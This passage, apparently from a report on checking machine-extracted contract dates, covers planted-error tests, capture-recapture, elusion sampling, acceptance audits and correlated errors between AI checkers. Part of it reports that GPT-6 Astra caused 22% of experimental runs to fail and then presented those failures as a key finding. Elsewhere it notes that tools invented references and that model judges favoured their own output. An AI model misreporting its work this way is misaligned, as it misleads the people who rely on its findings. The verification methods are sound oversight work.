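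Getting to the source was often the first difficulty. Some links led to the wrong page or to one that no longer existed, and one researcher asked three times for sources and received invented references. Some tools listed many more sources than they cited in the answer. In one case there were 33, which left the reader to work out which ones mattered.

Finding the passage could be just as hard, because the tools rephrased what they had read. One researcher searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found the passage only after removing the word "theory". Others gave up on such searches. The tools rarely gave an exact location, although one supplied a page number for a quotation. An office can avoid much of this work by having the machine store the original words and page number with each date, and by opening the full contract at that page. Because these references are sometimes wrong,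 the clerk also needs to be able to search the rest of the contract and the supplier's folder.

Some sources looked relevant but did not support the answer. The tools often began by rephrasing the question, and the titles they listed seemed to fit, so researchers discovered the mismatch only by reading further. Labels could also mislead them, and one researcher rejected a paper because the tool had wrongly called it a systematic review. A clerk could make the same mistake with a file labelled "superseded" and never open the amendment inside.

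Researchers who knew a paper or topic well became suspicious when an answer differed from what they remembered. One who lacked such knowledge admitted accepting answers that sounded plausible. But familiarity also reassured some researchers, who accepted answers because they recognised the authors or ideas. A clerk who knows a supplier well might likewise approve a date because it matches the old contract.

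Researchers also weighed the effort of a check against its value. One noticed that a summary named the wrong version of a model but left the error because it did not matter for the task. The same researcher then checked a point about the data that did matter. Six postponed checking until they needed the information for their own work. This saves effort if they never use it, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. In the office, someone has to check the date before it enters the calendar, because it may not be looked at again until the notice deadline has passed.

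Heavy workloads make these problems worse. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review which found that people overtrust a machine more often when its output is harder to verify. If the office sets a daily quota based on the time it takes to read one clause, clerks will have no time to search for amendments. The office should time the full six-step check on a few ordinary and amended contracts before setting the quota.

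A check that finds no error can also make people less likely to do the next one. One researcher in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study doubted a quotation, found its two halves in the source, and accepted the next two quotations without looking. After finding 20 correct dates from one supplier, clerks may accept the twenty-first without checking it, so the office should decide in advance which dates need the full check.

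## Measuring the errors that remain after checking

A log of corrections shows how many errors reviewers found, but not how many they missed. Suppose the office's clerks check all 10,000 dates and correct 350. Even if every correction was right, the machine may have made 350 errors and the clerks found them all, or it may have made 700 and they missed half. A fall in corrections is just as hard to interpret, because the machine may have improved or the clerks may have stopped opening the contracts. To estimate what the clerks missed, the office needs information from outside the log.

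### Planting errors

The office can change 50 correct dates to wrong ones before the review, keep a secret list of them, and count how many the clerks correct. If they correct 35, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. At a 70% rate, the 350 real errors the clerks corrected imply a total of about 500, of which they missed 150. Across the confidence interval, the number missed ranges from about 80 to 270. If the office planted 200 errors and the clerks caught 140, the range would narrow to about 110 to 200. Someone then has to correct every planted error the clerks missed before it reaches the calendar.

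These estimates hold only if the clerks find planted errors about as easily as real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught far more of the miscopied numbers than of the numbers that broke a rule of the task. If the office planted only miscopied dates but the machine's real errors were mostly missed amendments, it would greatly overestimate how many of those errors its clerks catch.

A test of AI reviewers of scientific papers, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), shows how to plant realistic errors. In one example, the abstract gives a speed-up of 2.5 times, while the results still give the correct figure of 2.25. Other changes strengthen a claim beyond the evidence or reverse a conclusion. A careful reader can find these errors because the correct information is still in the paper. The office could plant a similar error by entering the date a contract had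 before it was amended and leaving the amendment in the supplier's folder.

The office also needs to test for several kinds of error. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data from published documents and asked a language model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates, one of four pieces of random text, and none of the 40 entries in the wrong row or column. It also cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries.

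### Planted threats at airports

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for years. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. The officer learns immediately whether the threat was planted. Under European Union rules, officers who find too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

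Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 officers at one European airport saw over four years. The software aimed to plant a threat in 2.9% of bags. An officer needed to see about 100 planted images before the score was reliable enough for a rough comparison between groups, and an average of 214 before it reached the level the researchers recommend when a score has consequences for an individual. The office would therefore learn very little from ten planted dates per clerk about which clerks check best.

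The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and officers found 79% of the items. Officers who did well on planted images were more likely to pass these covert tests, so the image scores reflect real skill. But officers found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, and Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who finds 90% of planted images should not be expected to find 90% of real threats.

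One reason is that many planted threats look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images and considered 34% of them unrealistic. The share was 8% when the threat was in a bag and 65% when it was among loose items in a tray. Some threats were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

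Officers may also come to recognise images they have seen before. The average score at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, although the airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year. The researchers could not tell whether the officers had improved or learned the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

Planting errors also makes them more common, which may itself help people find them. If the office planted errors for only one week a year, it would measure how well clerks check when errors are unusually common. Planting a small number all year would give a better estimate. The clerks should also know that a date can be wrong even if nobody planted an error in it. The office should include some dates it has already verified, to measure how often clerks change a correct date to a wrong one, because the airport's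 data did not allow a measurement of false alarms.

### Comparing two reviewers

Two clerks who check the same dates separately can provide an estimate without any planted errors. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first clerk found 24 of the second clerk's 30 errors, or 80%. If the first clerk also found 80% of all the errors, there were 40 / 0.8 = 50. In general, the estimated total is:

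*N* = *n*₁ · *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each clerk found and *m* is the number they both found. Together the clerks found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 errors, so about four escaped both.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) traces its use in software inspection back to 1992. In a later test, researchers planted 15 to 29 defects in each of four documents to compare the estimates with the true numbers.

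For small counts, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 49.8 for the two clerks. The upper limit of its usual 95% interval is about 55, so the clerks may have missed up to nine errors.

The calculation assumes that one clerk's chance of finding an error does not depend on whether the other found it. Suppose there are 100 wrong dates, and 50 of them depend on amendments that are missing from the folders both clerks use. The clerks could still find 40 and 30 of the other 50, with 24 in common. The estimate would again be 50, but they would have missed 54 errors instead of the four it implies. The estimate is also too low in the more ordinary case where some errors are easy for everyone to find and others are hard, because both clerks find the easy ones, which makes *m* too large.

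*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) compares such estimates with an exact count. The test system replayed the recorded work of AI agents and counted every action, while the ordinary logs lost some records. When the estimates used two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were about 54 actions too low on average.

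Theodoro then compared the logs with the state of the data after the agents had finished, which is a different kind of evidence. The interval now contained the true count in 269 of the same 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded 23 other runs for technical faults, and counting all of them as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. In simulations, the method also failed under several conditions, and the estimate showed no sign of trouble. An office therefore has to judge whether its clerks' errors are likely to overlap from the way they work. It would learn more if one clerk read the contracts and the other asked the suppliers for their renewal dates.

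False corrections, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the second clerk also marked six correct dates as wrong, and the first did not, the estimate would rise from 50 to 40 × 36 / 24 = 60. Someone should confirm the errors on both lists before the office calculates the estimate.

### Sampling the discarded documents

Two clerks who read the same search results cannot estimate how many relevant documents the search missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no amount of checking inside the results can rule out a large number of missed relevant documents. They compare two hypothetical archives with identical search results, one where none of the discarded documents is relevant and one where all of them are. A reviewer who looks only at the results cannot tell the two apart. The proof covers legal searches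 and the passages a language model receives in retrieval-augmented generation.

Lawyers use an elusion test to estimate how many relevant documents a search missed. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association for legal document specialists, defines the test as a random sample of all the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. Suppose a contract dispute involves 100,000 documents. The lawyers read 10,000 that a program selected and find 2,640 relevant ones. They then draw 1,500 at random from the other 90,000 and find six relevant documents. That is 0.4% of the sample, which implies about 360 missed documents among the 90,000. Recall is then 2,640 / (2,640 + 360), or 88%.

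The estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only six relevant documents. The 95% interval for the number of missed documents is about 130 to 780, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 77% to 95%. Even when a sample contains no relevant documents, the search may have missed many. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a reviewer samples 300 documents from a discarded set of 70,000 and finds none that are relevant. The reviewer can then be 97.5% confident that the search missed at most 853. One relevant document in the sample would raise this limit to 1,287.

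Recall can be low even when only a small share of the discarded documents are relevant. If the lawyers had found only 360 relevant documents instead of 2,640, the same sample would give an estimated recall of 50%. They should therefore report recall and its interval as well as the 0.4%.

### Deciding when to stop a document review

In technology-assisted review, a program ranks the documents, lawyers read from the top, and the program learns from their decisions. The share of relevant documents in each new batch gradually falls, so the lawyers have to decide when further reading is no longer worth the cost.

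A common rule of thumb is to stop when a batch contains few relevant documents. Another is to continue well past the point where the number of relevant documents found starts to level off. These rules take little effort to apply, but they do not measure how many relevant documents remain unfound. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) also describes reviews that switch to randomly chosen documents near the end so that lawyers can estimate recall. Some commercial software does not allow this switch.

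*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) examines a stopping rule with a statistical guarantee. The lawyers first read a random sample of the whole collection and note which documents are relevant. They stop the main review once it has reached enough of those relevant documents. The table shows the rule applied to the 100,000 documents, about 3% of which are relevant, with a target of at least 80% recall at 95% confidence.

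| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must reach | Average recall when it stops | Documents to read for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | about 470 |
| 22 | 21 | 91% | about 730 |
| 29 | 28 | 93% | about 970 |
| 100 | 87 | 86% | about 3,300 |

With a small sample, the review has to go far beyond 80% recall before the lawyers can be confident that they have reached it. A larger sample takes longer to read but can let the main review stop sooner, although going from 22 to 29 relevant documents in the sample makes both the sample and the main review longer. If only 0.3% of the collection were relevant, each sample would need ten times as many documents.

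A team that runs an elusion test after every batch and stops at the first good result will sometimes stop because of a lucky sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the team fixes the search and the testing rule before anyone looks at the sample. If the result is poor, the team can use the missed documents to improve the search, but it then needs a new sample to test the improved version.

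ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that the people who judge the sample can also be biased if they know that someone has already rejected every document in it. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, address this by including blind judgments in the review itself. A simple precaution is to mix the sample with documents that the first reviewers accepted, without telling the new reviewers which ones those are.

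### Auditing released answers

The office can use acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection, to audit dates that go into the calendar unchecked. An inspector tests a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. The audit continues for as long as the machine is in use, unlike the pilot used to approve a release threshold before deployment.

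Suppose the machine releases 2,000 dates every quarter. A clerk checks 200 of them in full, and the batch passes if no more than three are wrong.

| Dates wrong in the batch | Average number wrong in the sample | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 98% |
| 1% | 2 | 86% |
| 2% | 4 | 43% |
| 4% | 8 | 4% |

The test reliably stops very bad batches, but 43% of batches with a 2% error rate pass. An office that could not accept 2% would need a larger sample or a stricter limit. A stricter limit would also fail more good batches, and each failure means extra checking.

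The office should decide in advance how it will respond to each result. If there are up to three errors, it corrects them and continues as before. If there are four to seven, it looks for a common cause, such as one supplier's amendments, sends all similar contracts to a clerk, and doubles the next sample. Eight or more errors would occur in only about one batch in 1,000 if 1% of dates were wrong, so the office stops releasing dates and has clerks check them until the machine passes a new test. It should replace the machine with its staff only if they make fewer errors on the same contracts.

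Good results can justify less checking. Five audits of 200 dates in a row without an error would cover 1,000 dates, and the true error rate would probably be below about 0.3%. The office could then halve the sample to 100 dates, and return to 200 after any failure or change to the machine.

An audit of released dates covers only part of the remaining errors, since reviewers also miss some of the dates they receive. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among answers released without review:

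error rate among released answers = *e* · (1 − *R*) / (1 − *b*)

Here *e* is the machine's overall error rate, *R* is the share of its errors that go to a reviewer, and *b* is the share of all answers that go to a reviewer. Suppose the machine gets 5% of 10,000 dates wrong, and the office sends clerks 20% of the dates, including 60% of the wrong ones. The dates released without review then have an error rate of 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 2.5%, which is 200 wrong dates. The clerks receive the other 300. At a detection rate of 70%, they miss 90, and if they change 2% of the 1,700 right dates they see to wrong ones, they add 34. The calendar then has 324 wrong dates, a residual error of about 3.2%, although the audit of released dates would show only 2.5%.

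### When the auditor is wrong

The auditor makes mistakes too, and when real errors are rare, a few false alarms can distort the result. If 1% of released dates are wrong and the auditor also objects to 1% of the right ones, the auditor will report about four errors in a sample of 200 instead of two, and the batch will probably fail. In the elusion test, an auditor who wrongly marked 0.2% of irrelevant documents as relevant would add about three to the count of missed documents. If three of the six documents counted as missed were false alarms, the estimated total missed would fall from 360 to 180, and estimated recall would rise from 88% to 94%.

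Cormack and Grossman report in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (2017) that, in a 2009 public evaluation of legal search, the best systems' estimated recall on four topics rose from under 20% to about 80% after a second person ruled on disputed documents. The first assessors had judged a sample that represented more than 700,000 irrelevant documents. Even though they rarely marked an irrelevant document as relevant, those mistakes made the systems appear to have missed thousands of relevant documents.

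An auditor who overlooks relevant documents causes the opposite error. If the auditor finds at least 70% of them, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's correction divides the upper limit on missed documents by 0.7. In the elusion test, this raises the limit from about 780 to 1,120 and lowers the bottom of the recall interval from 77% to 70%. The office can estimate the auditor's detection rate by planting errors in the audit sample.

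Sometimes nobody can say which of two judgments is right, even when the same expert made both. Virginia's senior records archivist had sorted 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration. At least two years later, he judged a sample of 2,798 again for Cormack and Grossman, without seeing his earlier decisions. Of the emails he classified as under a legal hold at least once, he classified 81% that way both times. The figure was 60% for archival records and 64% for restricted records. He then judged the 901 disputed emails a third time, again blind, and agreed with his first decision on some and his second on others.

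Different people usually agree less about which documents are relevant. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) re-examined a case study in which a generative AI tool had a recall of 88% and an older process had 64%, both measured against one expert's judgments. The older process kept only documents that a team of junior lawyers had also accepted, and the team had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. The process therefore could not have scored much above 64%, however well its software searched. When both sets of results were filtered by the same team's decisions, the AI tool's recall was 59.5%. Its apparent advantage came largely from disagreement between the junior lawyers and the expert about which documents were relevant.

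A third judgment can settle many disagreements with little extra work. If two clerks check 200 dates and disagree on 10% of them, a third clerk has to check only 20. In a simulation with old test data, Cormack and Grossman sent a second assessor only the documents on which a reviewer and the search program disagreed. This raised recall from 55% to 64% and precision from 81% to 82%, and it required about 750 judgments in addition to the 23,000 already made.

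The third clerk should not know who gave which date. The clerk should also check some dates on which everyone agreed, since a shared mistake never causes a dispute. If a date depends on a missing document, the clerk should contact the supplier instead of choosing between two guesses. If the dispute is about what counts as a renewal date, the office has to agree on a definition and apply it to the whole sample before recalculating the error rate.

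## Which checks a second machine can do

A full check of one contract can take a clerk many minutes, and measuring what the clerks miss takes more time. A second program could do much of this work in seconds. The office needs to know which parts of the check it can give to the program, and whether a clerk still has to do the rest.

### The case for replacing the reviewer

People are often poor at checking. At least 65% of the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed each serious error, and people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A program that examines each date separately is just as likely to catch a wrong date after a thousand correct ones.

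Programs also check citations much faster than people do. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 80 citations in the average 2024 paper at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. At five minutes per citation, a reviewer would need almost seven hours to check them all. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that takes a median of 11 minutes to find the works a manuscript cites and compare them with the manuscript's claims.

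Programs have matched or outperformed people on some checks. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a language model with a search engine fact-checked better than paid raters. Later work has focused on whether a cited source supports a claim. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on this question. An independent judge who reassessed 537 cases to study the disagreements agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original judges. In *Peerify* (2026), automated labels for claims made in peer reviews matched the consensus of human annotators on 271 of 300 claims.

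Experts also disagree with one another. In *Understanding before verifying* (2026), three experts labelled 1,444 citations by how well the cited article supported them. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.75, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. If a program agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, having an expert repeat its work may add little accuracy.

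### Sorting checks by what they need

This argument is stronger for some checks than for others, because they need different things.

| What the check needs | Questions | Example in the office |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Does the cited work exist? Does the quotation match the text? Do the figures add up? | The quoted clause is on the stated page, and the start date and terms give the date in the calendar |
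| A reading of the source | Does the source support the claim? | The clause provides for automatic two-year renewals |
| Judgement | Is the source trustworthy? Did the machine understand the question? | The contract on file is the one in force, and "renewal date" means the first day of the new term |

An ordinary program can apply a fixed rule without a language model. It can compare a quotation with a page character by character and do the date arithmetic the same way every time. People in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed 18% of miscopied numbers, but a program given the right cell of the right table will miss none. If the program receives the right page, the office has no reason to pay a clerk for this part of the check.

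### Checking that a cited work exists

The available tools for looking up references still make many errors, although the task seems to need only a fixed rule. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified the references by hand and found 33 with problems, including wrong titles, mismatched authors and works that nobody could trace.

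| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools often misread references in PDF files, and the databases they searched did not contain every real work. So even an exact rule can produce false alarms when the program applies it to faulty information. An office that looks up contract numbers in its own complete register would avoid most of them.

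False alarms matter more when invented references are rare. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, or 39 in every 10,000. If RefChecker performed as it did in the test, it would flag about 38 of those 39, along with roughly 5,050 real references. A person would have to check more than 130 flagged references for each invented one, but could skip the 4,900 or so it didn't flag, of which only about one would be invented.

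Researchers who look for invented references use people for the last step. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports a search of more than 17,000 papers in which a systematic screen listed candidates and people verified each one. The researchers treat their total as a minimum, since nobody checked the references that the screen passed. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 candidates in computing education papers, and manual checking confirmed only 30. One of the 30 credited prominent scholars in the field with a paper they had never written. *CiteAudit* (2026) includes a test set for measuring automatic checkers, and even there people confirmed the labels after a model had gathered the evidence.

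This division of work could also suit the office. Suppose its first machine gets 1% of the 10,000 dates wrong, and a second program flags 80 of the 100 wrong dates and 5% of the right ones. Clerks then check only the 575 flagged dates. If they correct 70% of the wrong ones and spoil 2% of the right ones, they remove a net total of about 46 errors, which saves about $8,000 after paying for their time. In the earlier calculation, the office lost $45,600 at this error rate when clerks checked every date. If the program could change dates without a clerk's review, its 495 false alarms might all become wrong entries.

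### Checking that a source supports a claim

Results for this check vary widely. Thakur and colleagues had people and GPT-4o judge whether a passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence that cited it. The people and GPT-4o agreed in 56% of 6,742 cases. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases, while the people found none in 35%. An independent judge's verdicts suggest that the people were sometimes wrong, but in the office leniency is more dangerous than strictness, because it lets an unsupported date enter the calendar without a flag. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current models would probably do better.

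In the study's second part, people saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and the two matched in 72% of cases. The topics were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but some of the increase may be automation bias. A clerk who sees the second program's verdict before judging is also a less independent check on it.

RefVerifier's verdicts matched human verdicts on 71% of claims in real manuscripts. Its developers are still working on subtle overstatements, where the source supports only a weaker version of the claim. They also plan to keep human reviewers in control.

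*GANDR* (2026) describes a system that writes legal answers and checks their citations in two stages. A fixed rule tests whether each citation is in the right format and leads to a real source, and a language model then judges whether the source supports the claim. Two law-trained annotators agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims. On those claims, the model chose the same verdict as the annotators, out of four options, only 45.8% of the time (kappa 0.275). The model and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked support but chose different labels for it, so the model may be better at flagging unsupported claims than its score suggests. However, the annotators confirmed the model's "miscited" label for only 15 of the 35 claims that received it.

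The test of GANDR also could not detect dropped claims, because the model split each answer into separate claims and the annotators judged only those on its list. Claims that something does not exist were another difficulty, because there may be no passage to cite. For example, a program can confirm an entry of "no renewal clause" only by reading the whole contract and every amendment.

Peerify's 90% is the best of these results, and the automated labels did about as well on subjective claims as on objective ones. Most of the remaining disagreement was about where partial support begins, which human annotators also had to settle by discussion. But these labels came from the process that built the test, so a verifier in everyday use may do worse. The office should use planted errors to measure a program's detection rate and false alarms on its own contracts, as it would for a clerk. It should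 then use expert judgments to set the score at which the program accepts a date.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

An office might run two programs and send a date to a clerk if either one objects. How much the second program adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of errors that each program misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both miss:

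*p*₁ · *p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the share of errors that both programs would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the additional share that both miss because their misses are correlated. If each program misses 20% of errors, the first term is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. With a correlation of 0.6, the second term is 0.6 × 0.16, or 9.6%, and the total is 13.6%. The table applies this formula to 500 wrong dates.

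| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Wrong dates that neither flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20 |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 44 |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 68 |
| 1 | 20% | 100 |

One program alone would leave 100 wrong dates unflagged. A second program would catch 80 of those if its errors were independent of the first's, but only 32 if the correlation were 0.6. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between two models' errors, so the third row is realistic.

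Making the second program more accurate can help more than making its errors less correlated with the first program's. If the second program missed 10% of errors instead of 20%, with the correlation still at 0.6, the pair would miss 9.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.4 without improving the program would reduce the pair's misses only to 10.4%. A second program also adds false alarms. If each program wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,500 correct dates, one program would send clerks 475 of them, and two independent programs would send about 926.

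### How often models make the same mistake

Models from different companies share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to asking whether a source supports a claim. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

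The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is their average correlation. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above about 2.6. On the same measure, human annotators were worth 5.8 votes on this set of sentences and 4.0 to 4.8 on two others.

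All nine models agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 9% of them. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" were defensible readings. Unanimous models should be right more often on plain contracts.

The result was similar for legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

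Forecasting errors overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. Accurate models make fewer errors, but a second accurate model will catch a smaller share of them.

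A common remedy is to buy the checker from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, using two methods to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, and the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the office would learn more by testing a particular pair on its own contracts than by comparing brand names.

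Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The office could ask each program, in separate questions, whether a contract next renews before 1 January 2028 and whether it next renews on or after that day. Exactly one is true, so a program that accepts both must have made a mistake. In the researchers' tests of models' written answers, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It would not expose an amendment that both programs missed, because both would consistently give the later date.

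### When a model judges its own work

A model may also be biased when it checks its own answers. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that models acting as judges preferred their own output.

If a clerk and the machine disagree about a date, the office should not ask the same machine to choose between them, because it would be judging its own output. A model from another company would avoid that problem, but it might misread the clause in the same way.

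### What peer reviewers would delegate

Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who review scientific papers and surveyed 203 more about checking citations. The interviewees checked few citations, mainly those a paper's argument depended on. In the survey, 88% named lack of time as an obstacle and 63% had trouble finding the exact statement in the source. For many citations, an automatic check would therefore be the only check, which makes even an imperfect program easier to justify.

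The survey offered five levels of automation, from doing everything by hand to leaving the whole check to AI. Reviewers wanted AI to have less autonomy in checking citations for methods, theories and criticism than in checking background citations. When reviewers described in their own words the tools they would like, 35% wanted help finding the supporting passage, 19% wanted a check that the claim reflected the source, and 7% wanted a check that the source existed. One interviewee said people should stay involved because, if everything were delegated, "I don't think I can take responsibility as a reviewer anymore."

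These are preferences, and the study did not test whether reviewers check the important citations better than a program would. Another interviewee thought 90% of citations were impossible to verify without knowing the field well. Only about 3.5% of the researchers contacted completed the survey. Reviewers in Asia and Oceania were willing to give AI more autonomy than those in Europe.

### What a person adds after an automatic check has passed

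A person who repeats the program's check may catch fewer of the errors it missed than a second program would. Suppose the first program misses 20% of the 500 wrong dates, and misses correlate as errors did in Shi and colleagues' tests, at 0.60 between two programs and 0.41 between a program and a person. A second program that also misses 20% would leave 68 wrong dates. A clerk who misses 40% would leave about 80, because the clerk's lower accuracy outweighs the smaller overlap in misses. If that clerk used separate information, such as the supplier's own list of renewal dates, and so missed errors independently of the program, only 40 would remain.

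The clerk's time is therefore better spent on what the program did not check, such as whether a real, accurately quoted source applies to the case at hand. Fang and colleagues describe a short letter from 1980 reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who were given narcotics and had no history of addiction. Later works have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive, and a 2017 study found that fewer than 20% of these citations mentioned the limit to hospital patients. All of these citations would pass a check that the letter exists. A program that compares each claim with the letter could catch many of the overstatements, but someone still has to decide whether a short letter about hospital patients is good enough evidence for treating people at home.

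Another is whether the machine drew the right conclusion from a correct figure. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried GPT-6 Astra on the group's own research tasks, including an experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set those models' output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Checking the 22% against the logs would have confirmed the figure, but someone still had to ask whether the failures came from the models or the set-up.

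Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Even so, some tasks that need a person now will not need one later. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The office could similarly give its second program every document in a supplier's folder, instead of the passages the first machine found, and have it look for amendments.

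That would catch the 2023 amendment from the opening example if the amendment were in the folder. If only the supplier had a copy, the wrong date would pass every automatic check, and the office would find the error only if a clerk asked the supplier.

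## What is gained and lost when no person checks

If the office's calendar program sends termination notices using unchecked dates, it saves clerks time on every contract but ends some by mistake. Blockchains have relied on unchecked facts for years, and their failures are easy to study because the money moves at once and the records are public. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and a smart contract is a program on it that makes payments when certain conditions are met. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) explains that a smart contract cannot look up facts for itself because all the computers must get the same result when they run it, and a website could give them different answers at different times. An information oracle has to supply the facts instead.

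### Data feeds

The simplest oracles supply numbers such as prices. In Chainlink, the largest oracle network, independent operators each fetch a price from outside the blockchain, and the network combines their answers into one figure. Lending programs use these figures to decide whether a borrower's collateral still covers a loan. If the collateral's price falls too far, the program sells it immediately. A person who took ten minutes to confirm the price would delay a sale that may need to happen within seconds.

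A common way to combine the answers is to take the median, the middle value. If five operators report $99.90, $100.00, $100.10, $100.20 and $250.00, the median is $100.10, while the average is $130.04. One faulty operator therefore has little effect on the result. But if three of the five copy the same wrong price from one website, the median will be wrong too.

Even a feed that works perfectly can report a price that someone has manipulated. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a blog post by Gensyn, which is developing its own oracle, describes an attack in October 2022. The attacker pushed up the price of a token called MANGO on a market with little trading, borrowed against the inflated value, and left with about $114 million. Buyers had paid that price, so comparing the feed with the market would have revealed nothing wrong. Kota cites an estimate that 41 attacks of this general kind cost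 blockchain finance more than $400 million in 2022.

An oracle with one source is especially easy to attack. In April 2026, bets on the temperature in Paris depended on a single airport sensor, whose readings contradicted every other weather source in the city. One trader won more than $21,000. According to Gensyn, the authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer. The office would have a similar weakness if suppliers could upload documents to the folder its machine reads, because a supplier could add a false amendment.

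A source can also be wrong without any dishonesty. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* describes bets on when an American government shutdown would end, which were settled by what a government website showed. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website did not change until the next day, so people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost.

### Optimistic oracles

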